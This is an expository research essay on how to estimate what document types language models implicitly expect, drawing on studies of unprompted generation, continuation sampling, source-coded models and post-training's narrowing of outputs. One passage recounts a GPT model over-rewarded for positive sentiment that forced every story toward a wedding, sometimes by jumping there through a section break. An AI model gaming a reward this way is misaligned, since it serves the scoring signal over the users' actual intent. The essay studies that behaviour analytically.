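For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, 16,000 from each of 16 models. Each text started from one of 36 prompts, such as "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "This article presents" or a punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from an assistant's reply, because with it the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. They then used GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, to label each text by topic.

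The four model families wrote about different things. GPT-OSS models produced programming text 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama models wrote literary text most often, but it made up only 9.1% of their output. DeepSeek models wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because they had trained on many exams.

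All 16 models had been post-trained as instruction-following, reasoning or hybrid models, so their shares can't be used as a base model's prior. GPT-OSS's tendency to produce code and mathematics could come largely from post-training. The labels also describe topics, not document types. A hospital's website and a story about a surgeon could both count as medicine, and an essay on Russian novels would count as literature.

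The prompts also influenced the results. Openings like "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation marks and conversational openings led to more mathematics and programming. The shares changed little when Kwon and Zou split the prompts into two sets with the same mix of styles, but this shows only that the estimate is stable for that mix. Averaging over 36 prompts gives an average of 36 posteriors, which equals the prior only if the prompts represent the ways documents really begin.

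A model can be good at a subject that makes up only a small share of its samples. GPT-OSS models wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but they don't necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Similarly, a base model that rarely starts a forum thread may still write a good one when it fits the context.

In 6.8% of the outputs, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut each text where the repetition began and labelled the part before it. One Llama output repeated invitations to follow somebody on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Such lines usually appear at the bottom of a web page, so traces of page layout evidently survive post-training.

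### Sampling from the middle of a rollout

To estimate a posterior over document types, researchers can stop a rollout after, say, 3,000 tokens and sample many separate continuations of the same text. They then classify each continuation and calculate the share of each type. Repeating this after 4,000 and 5,000 tokens shows how each type's share changes as the text gets longer.

Suppose that comments have a 25% chance of following the story, as in the earlier worked example. With 200 continuations, the standard error of the estimated share is

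√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. Estimates would usually fall between 19% and 31%, which is good enough to distinguish 25% from 50% but not from 30%. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% between two points in a rollout would take more than 600 continuations at each point. Rare types are easy to miss altogether. If a type has a true share of 1%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 continuations belongs to it.

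The outcome needs a fixed end point, such as "comments appear before token 10,000". Let F(text) be the probability of that outcome when the model continues from the text so far. Continuing means drawing a next token w and then continuing from the longer text, so

F(text) = Σ P(w | text) × F(text, w), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

F is therefore a martingale for any model, however bad its inference, as long as the rollout and the continuations use the same sampling settings. So finding no drift in the average of these curves over many rollouts is not evidence that the model performs exact inference. If researchers instead counted only comments "within the next 2,000 tokens", the curve could rise or fall just because the window moves. Calibration is a better test of the model's inference. If comments follow in 40% of the continuations but on only 25% of real pages with the same opening,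 the model is wrong about such pages or makes errors later in its continuations, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which.

The closest precedent is *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, which generated one response to each prompt. At each position in the response, it took up to 10 tokens to which the model gave at least 5% probability, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model identified the outcome of each continuation, and the paper weighted the outcomes by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. This took about a million tokens per response, so the paper studied only 30 examples for each of seven tasks.

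In the story task, the prompt gave a first sentence and two possible endings, and the model had to reach one of them. The likely ending changed abruptly in only 7% of the stories, compared with 63% in a task that involved joining the last letters of four names. But the average story had only a 27% chance of reaching its end without the sampler drawing a token that would have shifted the probabilities of the two endings by at least 42 percentage points.

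A rollout that stays a story may therefore have come close several times to becoming something else. Researchers who resampled only from rollouts with a visible shift would miss these cases. The important tokens can also look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was either $504 or $3,528, depending on whether the model opened a bracket.

The experiment used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5, and the two fixed endings left no room for a comment thread. With only 30 continuations, a share of 25% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. These percentages would not carry over to a base model, although the method would be easy to apply to one.

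### Computing a posterior from source labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that can estimate where a text came from without generating any continuations. Each training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews, and the model learned to predict the text given the code. When the text starts with "A knife", the model continues with a scene involving screaming and a spider if the code is Horror, or a customer's opinion of the knife if it is Reviews.

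To find the likely source of a text, researchers can run the model on it once with each code to get P(text | source), then apply Bayes' rule with a prior over sources. Suppose a 100-token passage has a perplexity of 20 with the Books code and 21 with the Reviews code. The passage is then (21/20)¹⁰⁰, or about 130, times as likely under Books. If reviews are nine times as common as books, the odds for Books are still about 15 to 1, a posterior probability of 94%.

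CTRL always receives the control code as input and never predicts it, so it provides the likelihoods but not the prior, P(source), which has to come from elsewhere. An ordinary base model's output depends on both the prior and the likelihoods, but it doesn't show their separate contributions or label the document type.

A single source can also contain several document types. Keskar and colleagues gave all the text from a Reddit forum the same code, whether a passage was a story or a question. Each code applied to a whole training sequence of 256 or 512 tokens, so the codes wouldn't mark where a story gave way to comments.

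Researchers could train a similar model with codes for whole page types, such as "story alone" and "story with comments". Scoring a rollout under each code would then give a posterior over page types at every token, with much less computation than sampling 200 continuations at each point. This would be the labelled model's posterior, which could differ from that of the base model that wrote the rollout. If the labelled model gave comments a 25% chance but the base model's continuations contained them 60% of the time, researchers would know where to look for a problem.

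### Why the shares can mislead

The sampling settings can completely remove a document type from the results. Kwon and Zou used a temperature of 1 but set top-p to 0.9, which can exclude up to a tenth of the probability at each step. Suppose 8% of the documents that follow some prompt are recipes, and every recipe starts with a word rare enough for top-p to exclude. The sample would contain no recipes, and no later correction could recover them.

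Classification errors are easier to correct if researchers know how common they are. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of continuations with comments but also applies that label to 10% of the others. A true share of 25% would then appear as

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30.

Working backwards gives an estimated true share of (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. The correction is unreliable for rare types. A true share of 2% would appear as 11.6%, most of it false positives, so a small mistake about the error rate could reduce the estimate to zero or double it. Error rates measured on real web pages may also be wrong for generated text. Even for broad topics, pairs of labelling models in Kwon and Zou's study agreed on only 72% to 75% of texts.

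Continuations can also be too short to reveal the document type. A story followed by comments looks just like a story alone until the comments begin. Suppose 25% of continuations would eventually contain comments, starting at points spread evenly over the next 10,000 tokens. If researchers stop sampling after 2,000 tokens, they will find comments in only 5%. Of the rest, only those that reached an end-of-text marker have clearly finished without comments. Counting the ones that were cut off as plain stories would make comments look too rare.

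Longer continuations reduce this problem, but they take more compute and allow more errors to accumulate. Sampling 200 continuations of 10,000 tokens at each of 20 points in a rollout takes 40 million tokens. Researchers could reduce this number by ending each continuation when the first comment appears.

### How post-training changes the samples

After post-training, how often a model gives an answer may no longer match the probability its training text supports. If that text supports a claim with 80% probability, sampling in proportion would give "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. Developers would usually prefer an assistant that answers "probably" every time, but the frequency of that answer doesn't measure how likely the claim is.

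In one extreme case, every story a GPT model wrote led to a wedding party. Janus recounts this in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, as told by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally gone too far in rewarding the model for positive sentiment, as scored by another model. The stories usually reached the wedding by a reasonable route, but one used a section break to jump to a wedding scene unrelated to the story before it.

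That break would look much like a base model abandoning one document for another, but it isn't evidence that weddings were common in the training text. Suppose one base-model story in 10,000 ends at a wedding, and the reward multiplies the odds of that ending by a million. About 99% of stories would then end at a wedding. Section breaks would also become more likely, because a wedding scene can follow a break in any story.

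Janus suggests that the break might be power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position from which more outcomes are possible, but the reward alone seems enough to explain it. Janus also predicted that the model would use more breaks when the prompt offered no short, plausible route to a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it. The story is second-hand and includes no counts, and the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

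Measuring entropy might not have revealed the problem. A commenter on *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* compares the wedding model to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory. The model's next-token probabilities could be as spread out as usual even if every continuation ended up at a wedding. Sampling complete continuations would quickly show this.

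Raising a tuned model's temperature doesn't restore the base model's distribution. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus asked text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, whether bugs are real. At temperature 1, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. When Janus changed words partway through an answer, the model often returned to almost the same final sentence. Janus had not found this behaviour in the base model, even at low temperatures. These are one user's trials, but they suggest checking whether continuations from many different points in a text keep ending the same way. If they do, the endings probably reflect the tuning more than the text.

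*Narrative Flattening* measured the effect of three successive stages of post-training on OLMo 3 32B: supervised training on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for stories from *The New Yorker*. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence, and "conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. Style variance is how much writing style differs between continuations, with human text set to 1.

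| Source of the continuation | Conflict | Neutral | Style variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 20.0% | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 46.6% | 13.2% | 6.03 |
| After supervised training | 10.6% | 35.0% | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 8.4% | 43.1% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 45.1% | 0.52 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model less than half as much. Variation between five continuations of the same opening fell to 43% of the base model's level by the final stage. This variation is close to a measure of a posterior's spread, but it concerns style rather than document type. The software also stopped at the end-of-text marker, so the study couldn't have recorded any boundary crossings.

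The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which gives unlikely tokens more weight, and a top-p of 0.95, so the base model's figures don't cleanly measure the model's probabilities. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human text, which suggests that many of its continuations had lost normal punctuation. A classifier trained on ordinary literary sentences may not work well on such text.

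Classifier errors can also make real differences look smaller. When the researchers simulated their classifier's mistakes, a true gap of about 20 percentage points between human authors and the final model in conflict and surprise combined shrank to 10.3 points. They conclude that their main comparison understates the effect of post-training, which is reasonable if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text.

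Only the tuned models received instructions, which asked for story text with "no commentary, no metadiscussion". If the tuned models produced less authorial comment, the instructions, rather than post-training, could be the reason.

To separate the two effects, the researchers put the instruction in front of the base model's prompt as plain text. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, this alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 to 0.70, compared with 0.37 for the final model. Most of the narrowing therefore required no change to the model. This fits the inference explanation, because an instruction to continue a story is strong evidence about what the rest of the document contains. But the same instruction barely changed style variance on the other two collections of stories, where the variance was already at or below the human level.
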